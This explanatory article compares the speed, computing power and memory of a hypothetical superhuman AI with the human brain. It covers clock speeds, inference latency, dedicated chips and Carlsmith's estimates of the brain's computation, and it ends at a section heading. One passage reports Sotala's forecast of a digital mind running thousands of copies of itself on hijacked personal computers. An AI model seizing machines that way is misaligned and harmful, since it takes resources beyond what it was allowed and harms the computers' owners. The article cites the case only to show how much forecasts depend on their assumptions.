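# Speed and Resource Advantages of a Superhuman AI over the Human Brain

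## What is being compared: speed, computing power, memory and communication

A superhuman AI outperforms the best humans, either in one domain or across nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has yet built the broad kind. Most writers who discuss it expect it to think much faster than a person because it would run on computer hardware, and many expect it to remember more and communicate faster too. The standard version of the argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists ten advantages that digital minds would have over biological ones. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, reprints the list on its page *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

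Half of the list concerns hardware. By Bostrom's figures, the working elements of a computer switch about ten million times faster than neurons fire. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres per second at most, and through optical links at the speed of light. Bostrom calculates that if any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a message and a reply within ten milliseconds, a brain can be no more than about 60 centimetres across, while an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet. A computer can also have more elements, because it can fill a warehouse, while the skull and the body's energy supply limit the brain to somewhat under 100 billion neurons. Storage can grow in the same way, whereas people keep only four or five items in working memory at once. Microprocessors also don't tire after a few hours of work or decline after some decades, as brains do.

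The other half concerns software. Programmers can edit a digital mind and test the result, which is very hard to do with living tissue. They can also copy it together with everything it has learned, whereas children are born without their parents' knowledge. Bostrom expects copies with a common goal to avoid many of the quarrels of human groups, and to pass on memories and skills by swapping files. He adds that swapping memories requires a standard format, so it wouldn't work between all machines. Designers could also add specialised modules for engineering or business strategy, much as the brain has dedicated machinery for vision.

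Forecasters care about the size of these gaps because it affects how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes a "speed explosion", in which digital researchers design faster computers, move onto them, and so finish the next design sooner, until some slow step such as manufacturing limits the pace. Small advantages also matter, since a mind that runs 10% faster gains more than a month of thinking each year.

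The jump beyond human level may not be sudden. A contributor to *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, asked why a human-level AI able to read at enormous speed would not have read most of the internet on its way to that level. Similarly, if extra hardware is cheap, developers would probably have bought plenty of it by then. If so, developers would have used part of the speed advantage to reach human level, and only the rest could carry AI beyond it. The objection seems to fit language models well, because their developers train them on vast amounts of text before anyone uses them.

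### How neurons, chips and language models work

A neuron at rest is about 70 millivolts more negative inside than outside, as the Queensland Brain Institute's *Action potentials and synapses* explains. Inputs from other neurons push this voltage up or down. When together they bring it to around −50 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike runs along the axon, the cell's output fibre, to the synapses, its junctions with other neurons. There it releases a chemical that crosses a gap of 20 to 40 nanometres and raises or lowers the next cell's voltage. For a moment after firing, the neuron cannot fire again. This refractory period, described in the nerve physiology review *“Knowing It Before Blocking It,” the ABCD of the Peripheral Nerves*, is one reason spike rates are limited.

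Spikes are all-or-nothing, but synapses can change in strength, and much of what a brain learns consists of these changes. Rana, Babushkina and colleagues (2025), in *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces*, treat the synapse, rather than the neuron, as the brain's most basic computing unit. They also point out that chemical changes lasting minutes or hours accompany the millisecond signals. Multiplying the number of neurons by a firing rate therefore leaves out much of this activity. Billions of neurons working at the same time make up for the slowness of each one.

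Computer chips consist of transistors, which switch between on (1) and off (0), according to *AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Engineers combine transistors into circuits that add and multiply, and a clock drives these circuits through billions of cycles a second. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, says an ordinary central processor has 8 to 16 cores, each of which works through complex tasks in sequence. A graphics processor, or GPU, the usual chip for AI, has thousands of simpler cores that work at once.

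Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps such as additions) performed per second. TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer* calculates it as cores × clock speed × operations per cycle. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 16,896 general cores, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle. At about two billion cycles a second, they perform roughly 7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The chip also has separate circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of the computation neural networks require. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts the chip's speed with these circuits at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

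NVIDIA rates its 2026 Rubin chip at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 4-bit numbers, and the higher rating also assumes that the chip can skip some of the zeros. A comparison between a chip and a brain in FLOP/s is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the rating used. Chips also fall short of their ratings when data arrives too slowly from memory. How To Scale Your Model calculates that a program on one of Google's AI chips must perform about 240 operations for every byte it loads to keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy.

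A language model is a neural network that runs on such chips. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* compares the layers of a network to the floors of a tall building. The input enters at the bottom, each layer transforms it mathematically, and the result comes out at the top. The weights, the adjustable numbers that determine these transformations, store what the network learned in training. Text enters as tokens, which average about four characters or three-quarters of a word in English, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*.

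One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, yields a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. *All About Transformer Inference*, from How To Scale Your Model, explains that each pass has to wait for the previous one because its input includes the token that the previous pass produced. One way to reduce this delay is speculative decoding, in which the large model confirms several drafted tokens in a single pass. *Inference economics of language models*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, finds that this can double the speed. Reasoning models, on the other hand, generate many hidden tokens before the visible answer, so the length of the answer can greatly understate the work behind it.

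A language model can compute more than one word ahead. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal activity of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model as it completed a rhyming couplet. A representation of the rhyme word "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line. When researchers suppressed it, the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they inserted the concept "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Like words per minute for a human speaker, tokens per second therefore measures output and not how much thinking goes into each token.

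### Serial speed, throughput and latency

"Faster" can refer to several quantities, including throughput, serial speed and latency, and much of the confusion about AI speed comes from mixing them. Throughput is the total work a system completes per unit of time, counting everything done in parallel. If a clerk takes an hour to answer a letter and works eight hours a day, one clerk answers 8 letters a day and a thousand clerks answer 8,000. Serial speed is the number of steps a system completes per second when each step depends on the one before. Adding clerks doesn't increase it, because each reply still takes an hour. If each letter responds to the previous answer, a quicker clerk would speed up the exchange, but more clerks would not. Latency is the delay between an input and the output that depends on it. If the post takes two days in each direction, the sender waits four days and an hour,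 and a clerk who wrote instantly would save only the hour.

Amdahl's law, which Sotala cites, gives the speedup from using more processors when only part of a job can be divided among them. If a fraction *f* of the job can be divided among *n* processors, the job runs 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast as on a single processor. If *f* is 90%, the job runs only about ten times as fast with a thousand processors, and a million would hardly improve on that, because the undivided tenth still takes the same time. Sotala adds that extra processors can still be useful because they can handle a larger problem, or produce a more detailed answer, in the same time.

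Jobs differ in how much of the work can be divided among processors. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, gives two examples. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 steps on one processor but only ten rounds on many, because they can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on. Calculating the paths of three bodies that attract one another by gravity can't be divided this way, because each position depends on the one just before. Adding processors cannot reduce the total time below that of the longest chain of dependent steps.

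Language models show the same trade-off. How To Scale Your Model calculates the best possible speeds for Llama 2-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, on eight Google chips. If the chips work on one text, each token takes 5 milliseconds, so the text grows by 200 tokens per second. If they work on 240 texts at once, the total rises nearly fivefold, to 964 tokens per second. But each step then takes 249 milliseconds, so each text grows by only about 4 tokens per second, roughly fifty times slower than before. The larger job would also need about thirteen times the memory that eight chips have. A figure for tokens per second means little unless one knows whether it describes a single text or the total across all texts.

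Operators can't keep speeding up work on a single text by spreading it across more chips, because the chips have to exchange results at every pass and each exchange has a fixed minimum delay. Epoch AI puts this delay at 30 microseconds for one common type of exchange, even for a single-byte message, and identifies such delays as a main reason companies don't serve language models much faster.

The advantages Bostrom lists improve different aspects of performance. Faster elements can raise serial speed, and faster signals reduce latency within the machine. More elements and more copies mostly raise throughput, and whether they also produce an answer sooner depends on the task.

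Memory and communication are measured in bits. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The information rate of a person or a machine is the number of bits per second that matter to the task, excluding noise and anything predictable. A camera pointed at a blank wall may send millions of binary digits a second but convey almost no information. The letter *u* after a *q* in English text also adds almost none. Raw data rates and information rates can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a fair comparison has to use the same kind of rate for the brain and the computer.

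### Superhuman AI and the systems of late 2026

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes the cleverest people in nearly every field, including scientific work, social skills and wisdom. The definition excludes companies and the scientific community as a whole, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, which has enormous throughput but poor latency.

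The AI systems of late 2026 do not meet that definition, because they surpass people in some fields but not in others. Some systems have been superhuman in a narrow sense for years, such as AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at the board game Go. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, accordingly rates AI separately in nine domains, from language and problem solving to manipulation and robotic intelligence. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) propose in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that this unevenness arises because some brain functions shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, so systems that learn from records of what people do acquire them poorly. Their examples include monitoring one's own thinking, learning throughout life, and common-sense and social reasoning. Measuring a present-day system therefore shows how fast that system does a particular task, but is weaker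 evidence about a hypothetical system that could do everything.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Physics sets upper limits on computing, some of them very high. Sandberg cites a limit of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ logical operations per second for a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, in a state of matter resembling a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang. That is about 35 orders of magnitude above the 16-bit rating of a Rubin chip, so it is nearly useless as a forecast. His limit for ordinary matter is more informative. Computers could switch about five orders of magnitude faster before the energies involved broke chemical bonds. But Bostrom observed that studies of physical feasibility can at best establish what will happen if people want it to, and don't establish when it will happen.

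Researchers use neuroscience to estimate roughly how much computing the brain does, then express a machine's computing power as a number of brains. The two estimates that Bostrom used in 1998 differed by a factor of a thousand. A "brain-equivalent" of hardware is only a quantity of computing power, and the hardware does not think without suitable software.

Timed tests measure actual performance, including delays, errors and inefficiencies, but only on the tasks being timed. Mineault and colleagues find that current AI benchmarks measure few of the functions on their list, so a system can win every timed test and still be slow or helpless at work that nobody has tested.

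The conclusions of forecasting models depend on their assumptions, and changing a single assumption can change the result greatly. Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked personal computers. He assumed that it would hijack no more machines than the most successful human criminals had, that each machine would be a hundred times as powerful as in 2012, and that one copy would need 10¹³ FLOP/s. If a copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s instead, which is within the range of Bostrom's two estimates for the brain, the same calculation gives 12 copies.

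## Neurons and transistors: what component speeds imply

Bostrom gets his factor of ten million by dividing the clock speed of a modern microprocessor by the peak firing rate of a neuron. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, he puts the clock speed at about 2 billion cycles a second, or 2 gigahertz (GHz), and the firing rate at about 200 spikes a second, or 200 hertz (Hz). For signal speed, dividing the speed of light (300 million metres per second) by that of the fastest nerve fibres (120 metres per second) gives a factor of 2.5 million.

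Bostrom also infers from the firing rate alone that anything a brain does in under a second can't take much more than a hundred sequential steps, and may take only a few dozen. A person who recognises a face in half a second must therefore rely on huge numbers of neurons working in parallel. Brains are poor at long calculations in which each step needs the result of the last, and many of the most useful algorithms in computing are of that kind.

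The ratio falls to one million if we assume a neuron fires at 1,000 Hz, which some writers take as the upper limit, and a chip runs at 1 GHz. Clock speeds have hardly risen for two decades. Intel introduced a 3 GHz processor in 2002 and IBM a 5.5 GHz one in 2012, according to *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML*, a question on an online forum. NVIDIA's H100 runs at less than 2 GHz, slower than the 2002 Intel chip. AI hardware has improved mainly by doing more operations in each cycle, which raises throughput much more than serial speed.

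A bigger difficulty is that a spike and a clock cycle represent different amounts of work. A neuron combines the inputs from about a thousand synapses before it fires, whereas a transistor only switches on or off.

### A thousand operations per spike

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) allow for this difference in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by supposing that a computer needs 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one spike. A chip that performs a billion operations a second, one after another, could then do the work of a million successive spikes each second. A fast neuron fires about 100 times a second, so the chip would be 10,000 times faster. If thinking consisted only of such steps, the chip would do a year of human thinking in 53 minutes. The advantage would disappear only if each spike took at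 least ten million operations in sequence.

The phrase "1,000 transistor operations" caused an argument online in 2025. Some readers took it as a count of hardware or of total work, which would make it much too low. A neuron with a thousand synapses needs about a thousand multiplications per spike. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains around 5,000 logic gates of four transistors each, so one multiplication uses about 20,000 transistors. One critic would not rule out billions of transistor operations per spike.

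Other readers took the 1,000 as a count of clock cycles, with any number of transistors switching in each. A multiplication takes about eight cycles, and a machine with a thousand multipliers can do a thousand multiplications in the same time. It can then add the results in pairs, which takes ten rounds, as in Sandberg's example. If each round also takes eight cycles, the whole calculation takes 88 cycles, well under 1,000.

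Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation supports the second reading. They imagine hundreds of transistors representing the strength of one spike and changing state 1,000 times in series as the spike travels. They say the number covers the information a spike carries, but not the computation by which a neuron "decides" to fire. They know of no agreed figure for that computation, but would be surprised if it required well over a thousand transistor flips in series, because biological computation tends to be parallel.

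That seems a reasonable guess, but the result depends on it. The calculation also does not estimate how much hardware such a machine would need. It assumes a large enough supply of parallel circuits, and most of the practical difficulty is in providing that supply.

### Erdil's calculation for a real chip

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, objected to clock-speed comparisons before the book appeared. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil (2024) accepts that a GPU's clock ticks about once a nanosecond, but argues that the chip completes nothing useful in so short a time. Numbers have to travel from memory to the arithmetic circuits, and the chip needs time to set up each job. His example is NVIDIA's A100, which came out in 2020 and runs at up to 1.41 GHz. The table lists his figures, with conversions between cycles and times at that clock speed.

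| Event on an A100 | Clock cycles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One tick of the clock | 1 | 0.7 nanoseconds |
| Access to the nearest memory on the chip | about 30 | about 21 nanoseconds |
| Access to the next-nearest memory | 200–350 | 140–250 nanoseconds |
| Quickest matrix multiplication of any size | about 6,300 | 4.5 microseconds |
| Matrix multiplication that keeps the chip busy | about 140,000 | 100 microseconds |
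| Forward pass with 200 of these in sequence | about 28 million | 20 milliseconds |

A large language model has about 100 layers, and Erdil counts at least two sequential matrix multiplications (multiplications of large tables of numbers) per layer. At 100 microseconds each, the resulting 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds, so the model can produce at most 50 tokens per second in a single text. The chip can work on many texts at once, but this raises only its throughput. A forward pass thus takes 28 million clock cycles, more than Bostrom's factor of ten million.

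The limit of 50 tokens per second applied to the chips and practices of the time. Within seven months, Cerebras was serving a model with 70 billion weights at 450 tokens per second, using chips 57 times the size of an H100 (Willison, 2024). Erdil's figure of 100 microseconds also assumes that the operator wants to use the chip efficiently. If each multiplication instead took 4.5 microseconds, the shortest time possible, the 200 steps would take 0.9 milliseconds and the limit would rise to about 1,100 tokens per second.

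GPUs can't reach that speed with a large model, because they have to read its weights from memory for every token. Erdil's later model of these delays, published by Epoch AI, estimates the effect of dividing the weights among more chips. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion weights. A single H100 would need 106 milliseconds to read them, even if they fitted in its memory. With 42 chips, reading takes only 2.5 milliseconds, but the chips spend another 4.2 milliseconds exchanging results. The total is 6.7 milliseconds per token, or 148 tokens per second, which is the fastest speed possible in the simple version of Erdil's model. With four times as many chips, reading would take 0.6 milliseconds and the exchanges 9.2, so the model would generate text more slowly.

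Newer chips have not increased this kind of speed much. In the fuller version of the model, the highest possible speed for Llama 3 70B rises from 105 tokens per second on NVIDIA's V100 of 2017 to 152 on the H100 of 2022, even though the H100 does this type of arithmetic about eight times as fast. Epoch AI also finds that the delay per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so a model a hundred times larger would be about ten times slower on the same type of chip. If superhuman AI needs far larger networks than today's, their size would offset some of any hardware speedup.

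Erdil concludes that throughput, in FLOP/s, is a better guide to how fast AI "thinks" than clock speed. He doesn't deny that AI can be faster than people, but he warns against inferring its advantage on one task from its advantage on another. In the discussion below his post, he compares an AI output of 50 tokens per second, or about 20 words, with a quick typist's one word per second. AI is about 20 times faster in that comparison, while computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do. Quality also matters. Erdil points out that GPT-4 took longer per token than GPT-3.5 but was faster on hard problems because it could solve more of them.

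One commenter replied with a more modest claim. He expected that an AI would eventually do everything a good startup founder does from a desk, such as reading up on tax law, drafting job advertisements and redesigning a prototype, at 10 to 100 times the speed. Erdil thought something like this could happen, but through throughput and better software rather than low latency, and neither of them relied on the factor of ten million.

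### Building the network into the chip

A GPU is slow for its clock speed partly because it reuses the same arithmetic circuits for different parts of the network and has to fetch new numbers each time. In a brain, every synapse is a separate physical device that stores its own strength and acts on signals in the same place. Another commenter on Erdil's post, an engineer who works on AI chips, proposed building a computer this way, with a separate multiplier for every weight.

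He calculated how much more silicon this would take from the H100's rating, which implies about 564,000 multipliers working at 1.755 GHz. A network with 175 billion weights would need one multiplier for each weight, or about 310,000 times as much silicon. He estimated that the network could then run one to two million times faster than a brain whose neurons work at 1,000 to 2,000 Hz.

His own worked example gives a somewhat lower number. He supposes that a person takes 300 milliseconds to react and that the signal passes through at most 187 layers of neurons. If each layer takes ten clock cycles, the artificial version needs 1,870 cycles. It would have to run at about 6 GHz to finish in a millionth of the human time. At the H100's clock speed it would take just over a microsecond, which is about 280,000 times faster than the person. The example shows that Erdil's 20 milliseconds comes from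 how GPUs share their circuits, not from a general limit on silicon.

Erdil answered that the speed of light would limit such a large machine. A network on the scale of a brain might need 10¹⁵ multipliers, nearly two billion times as many as an H100 has. Since an H100 covers about 1,000 square millimetres, the chip would cover about 2 square kilometres. A clock signal has to reach every part of the chip before the next tick, and light takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, so the clock could run at no more than about 300,000 cycles a second (300 kHz). That would be 300 times faster than a brain running at 1 kHz, rather than a million times, and any signal that had to make a round trip within one cycle would reduce the advantage further. Smaller networks could run faster. By the same arithmetic, a chip for 175 billion weights would be about 18 metres across, and its clock could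 run at about 17 million cycles a second.

The engineer replied that nobody would build the machine as one chip with one clock. He would divide the multipliers among something like 10,000 chips, each with its own fast clock, and connect them with optical fibres. Groups of neighbouring chips would each compute one layer and pass the result on. This avoids Erdil's limit on clock speed, but another participant pointed out that signals still take time to travel, which adds to the delay for each token.

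The delay from signal travel depends on the machine's layout. In a machine one kilometre across, a 100-layer network whose signals crossed the whole machine at every layer would spend a third of a millisecond on travel, which alone would limit it to about 3,000 forward passes a second. If neighbouring groups of chips handled successive layers, so that signals crossed the machine only once, travel would take about 3.3 microseconds. Good engineering could therefore recover much of the speed that Erdil's estimate subtracts. Erdil is right, though, that there is a tradeoff between size and speed, because signals have to travel further when a mind needs more hardware.

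Engineers have since built a less extreme version of the dedicated machine. In February 2026, the Toronto startup Taalas announced chips that encode a finished model's weights directly in their transistors, as reported in The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026). The first chip holds Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights. The chip has about 53 billion transistors, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, or fewer than seven per weight. Giving each weight its own 16-bit multiplier would take about 20,000 transistors per weight.

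Taalas thus avoided most of the silicon cost the engineer had predicted, but it also gained much less speed than he had in mind. Bajic, the company's chief executive, reports 17,000 tokens per second for one user in *The path to ubiquitous AI*, or about 59 microseconds per forward pass. This is 340 times Erdil's limit of 50 tokens per second, but the model has about a third as many layers as the one Erdil considered.

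The chip has other drawbacks. Bajic says that storing the weights in only 3 or 6 bits made the model's answers somewhat worse. A finished chip can also run only the model it was made for (SiliconANGLE, *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon*, 2026), so each new model requires a new chip, which Taalas says it can design in about two months. Its second chip is meant for models of about 20 billion weights, and larger models would have to span several chips. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives a simulated speed of about 12,000 tokens per second for a model with 671 billion weights, but nobody has built the machine. If the simulation is right, such a model would lose only part of its speed to the links between chips.

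### Why the brain is slow

Jacob Cannell, founder of the cloud-computing company Vast.ai, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that slow components are a good use of the brain's limited energy. He takes 1 kHz as the upper firing rate of neurons and 100 metres per second as the speed of nerve signals, both about a million times slower than their electronic counterparts. He notes that each kind of system is about as wide as the distance its signals travel in one step. A nerve signal travels about 10 centimetres, roughly the distance across the brain, in the millisecond that a spike lasts, and a signal in a wire travels about as far in one cycle of a 1 GHz clock.

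Cannell calculates that digital circuits running at the brain's low voltage could still switch about a thousand times faster than neurons, so low voltage doesn't explain the brain's slowness. He attributes it to power use, which rises in proportion to the switching rate, and to the brain already operating close to the physical minimum energy for each operation. He estimates that an artificial brain with equivalent synapses would use 10 watts at 1 kHz, about as much as the real one, 10 kilowatts at 1 MHz, and 10 megawatts at 1 GHz. At 10 megawatts, a skull-sized device would be hotter than the surface of the sun.

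Energy also forces a choice between speed and memory. Moving information takes energy, so a given power supply limits how much can move per second. A designer can either read a small memory very often or read a huge memory slowly. Cannell argues that the huge, slow memory is better for an animal that has to learn from decades of experience. GPUs instead have a small memory that they read very often. He estimates that a single GPU of 2021 had enough computing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. An operator would need about 1,000 GPUs just to store the network. Those GPUs could then run about 1,000 copies of it at once at human speed, which would be easier than running one copy 1,000 times faster.

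This explains the brain well, but it limits machines less, because they don't have to run on 10 watts or fit inside a head. A modern processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre, so 10 megawatts would need only 10 square metres of chip. Engineers can cool that much silicon by spreading it out. Matching the brain's energy use per operation and its memory density would be harder. Without these, the machine would have to be much larger, and its signals would have to travel further.

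Another participant in the discussion of Erdil's post used the energy comparison to argue that AI could be fast. A processor one millimetre thick releases about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, roughly 100,000 times the brain's 0.01. Chip designers can usually raise clock speed by using more power, up to about 5 GHz, so he expected that anyone who could run the brain's computation in silicon could also run it many orders of magnitude faster. But comparing by volume overstates the gap, because chips have to be thin to shed their heat. Per square centimetre of surface, the gap is only about 1,000 times, using Cannell's figures for the brain.

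Cannell also concludes that, because the brain is so slow, evolution has made it accomplish a great deal in each step. He therefore doubts that even a superintelligence on ordinary hardware could think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock rate. His argument concerns the number of steps a thought requires, so it doesn't rule out an artificial brain with a faster clock outpacing a human one by the full ratio of their clock rates. But it does count against the further advantage Yudkowsky and Soares mention, that better algorithms would multiply the speed again.

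### From step speed to thinking speed

A machine's speed at a task depends on both the time per step and the number of steps, and current language models probably use many more steps than they need. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern starts from a programming task that a model completed in 1.5 seconds in 2025, and would not be surprised if developers could cut that to about 10 milliseconds. He proposes faster hardware, such as higher clock speeds with stronger cooling, or chips with the weights built in. He also proposes reducing the number of steps by merging several layers into one, training a model to do in a few forward passes what it used to reason out at length, or designing programming languages in which a whole program takes only a handful of tokens. The estimate is informal, and he doubts that anyone would often need programs so quickly, but it suggests that a further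 150-fold speedup is possible without new physics.

Faster steps can also make up for a less efficient algorithm. If a computer's steps are ten times faster than a brain's, it can run an algorithm with ten times as many steps and finish in the same time. A machine with much faster components may therefore have no speed advantage in practice, or it may match human performance before anyone finds an algorithm as efficient as the brain's.

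Erdil's figures of 50 tokens per second and 200 matrix multiplications per token imply that his language model completed 10,000 dependent steps each second. Bostrom puts the brain's limit at about 100. The model therefore completed sequential steps about a hundred times as fast as the brain, yet it produced words only about 20 times as fast as a typist and failed at much of the work a typist could do. The clock-speed argument is sound as a claim about what engineers could eventually build, since no known property of silicon or signalling limits a machine to human speed. But it can't establish how fast an existing system thinks, which also depends on how many cycles a useful step takes and how many steps a problem needs.

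## Estimates of the brain's computing power and energy use

Because neurons work in parallel, the speed of individual components isn't enough to calculate the brain's total computing power, and nobody can measure it directly. The most thorough attempt to estimate it is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for it.

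Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain at the tasks people do, given the right software, which could be very difficult to create. He puts the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required below 10%. Estimates between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from modelling the brain's mechanisms seem plausible to him. These probabilities express his own confidence, and he warns that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers.

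An amount of computation can be enough to do what the brain does without being equivalent to the brain's own processing. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only existing bridge across the river is made of steel. An engineer might calculate that 100,000 bricks are enough to do the job of that much steel. A better design might need far fewer, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "really" contains. Similarly, the brain is one system that can do what people do, and a different system might do it with less computation.

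The condition about software is just as important, because training a neural network takes far more computation than running it. The image classifier ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹. Hardware that could run a brain-like system may therefore be much too slow to train one.

Carlsmith considers four ways to estimate the brain's computing power. The mechanistic method adds up the computation needed to model the brain's cells. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do and scales up to the whole brain. The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply, and the communication method starts from how much information the brain moves.

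### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith gives the mechanistic method the most weight. Its core calculation multiplies the number of synapses in the brain by the rate at which spikes arrive at each one and by the number of operations a computer needs to work out each spike's effect.

The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in all. Carlsmith uses an average rate of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second for each neuron. Comparisons of component speed use 100 to 1,000 per second because that is the fastest a neuron can fire, but the brain's total work depends on the average rate. His main evidence is the brain's energy supply. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 per second would take more than the whole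 body consumes. Direct recordings often give higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells and miss the quiet ones.

Together these numbers give 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals per second. In the simplest model, each arrival raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. A computer can represent that with one addition, and 8-bit numbers would probably be precise enough. For the high end, Carlsmith allows 100 operations per arrival. Of these, 40 cover the way a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, a figure taken from one published estimate. The other 60 are a margin for anything else the simple model leaves out.

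The low values give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the high values give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The assumed spike rate alone accounts for much of the disagreement with older estimates. For his higher estimate in 1998, about 10¹⁷ operations per second, Bostrom assumed 100 spikes per second at each of 5,000 synapses per neuron, with five bits per signal. At one spike per second, the same calculation gives about 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

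A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. Since synapses outnumber neurons by at least a thousand to one, this might seem a negligible cost. But a synapse in Carlsmith's model costs nothing until a spike arrives, whereas he assumes that the computer has to update every neuron many times a second. The cost then depends on the model of the neuron:

- An artificial neuron of the kind used in AI, updated every 10 milliseconds, needs about 100 FLOP/s, or 10¹³ for the whole brain.
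- A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many firing patterns of real neurons, needs 13 operations per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the flow of charged particles through a neuron's membrane, needs 120 operations per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain.

Carlsmith expects that many computational neuroscientists would consider the Hodgkin–Huxley model more detailed than necessary, so the estimated computing power for firing decisions falls within the same range as that for synapses.

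The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate because nobody knows what procedure the brain uses. Carlsmith guesses that 1 to 100 operations per spike arrival would be enough. Many of the changes involved in learning are slow, and simple models of them take little computation. Energy use is a further, weak clue. By Lennie's figures, more than half of the energy used by the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, goes to ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else.

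Brains also signal in ways that don't involve standard synapses, but Carlsmith thinks these add little to the total. Neurons release small proteins called neuropeptides, but these drift slowly to whole groups of cells, and it may take around 400 spikes to release a single packet. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also do some signalling. They are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that glia don't do most of the brain's computing.

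### Where the count could go wrong

The estimate is low partly because it counts only the computation triggered by spikes. If a faithful model had to update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, even one operation per update would bring the total to between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Some processes may need even finer timing. Neurons in an owl's hearing system, for example, respond to time differences of less than ten microseconds.

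Carlsmith's biggest uncertainty about firing decisions concerns dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. Dendrites can combine inputs before they reach the cell body and even produce spikes of their own, but simple models treat them as wires that carry every input to the cell body. Including this processing does not necessarily add much computation. In a simple model, a neuron adds 1,000 inputs and applies one threshold-like function, which takes 1,010 operations if the function takes ten. If ten branches each add 100 inputs and apply their own function before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120.

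One experiment suggests a far higher computing requirement. In 2020, Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. They needed a network with seven layers, which Carlsmith estimates would take about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to run. At that rate, 100 billion neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

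The result shows that a neuron's behaviour can be hard to predict, but not that the brain uses all of that complexity. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does. The researchers thought a smaller network might work. They also proposed trying to teach a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits, a test that would provide much stronger evidence.

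The count could also be much too high. Suppose someone who didn't understand computers applied the mechanistic method to NVIDIA's V100, a chip from 2017. It has about 20 billion transistors and a clock speed of about a billion cycles per second, so one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip's real capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 200,000 times less, because one useful calculation takes many transistors. Neurons may likewise be parts of larger units. They are noisy, so the brain may use many of them to represent one quantity reliably, and one study found that about ten variables describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons.

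On balance, Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower estimates stronger. He also points out that his question favours them, since it is easier to show that a given amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary.

### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

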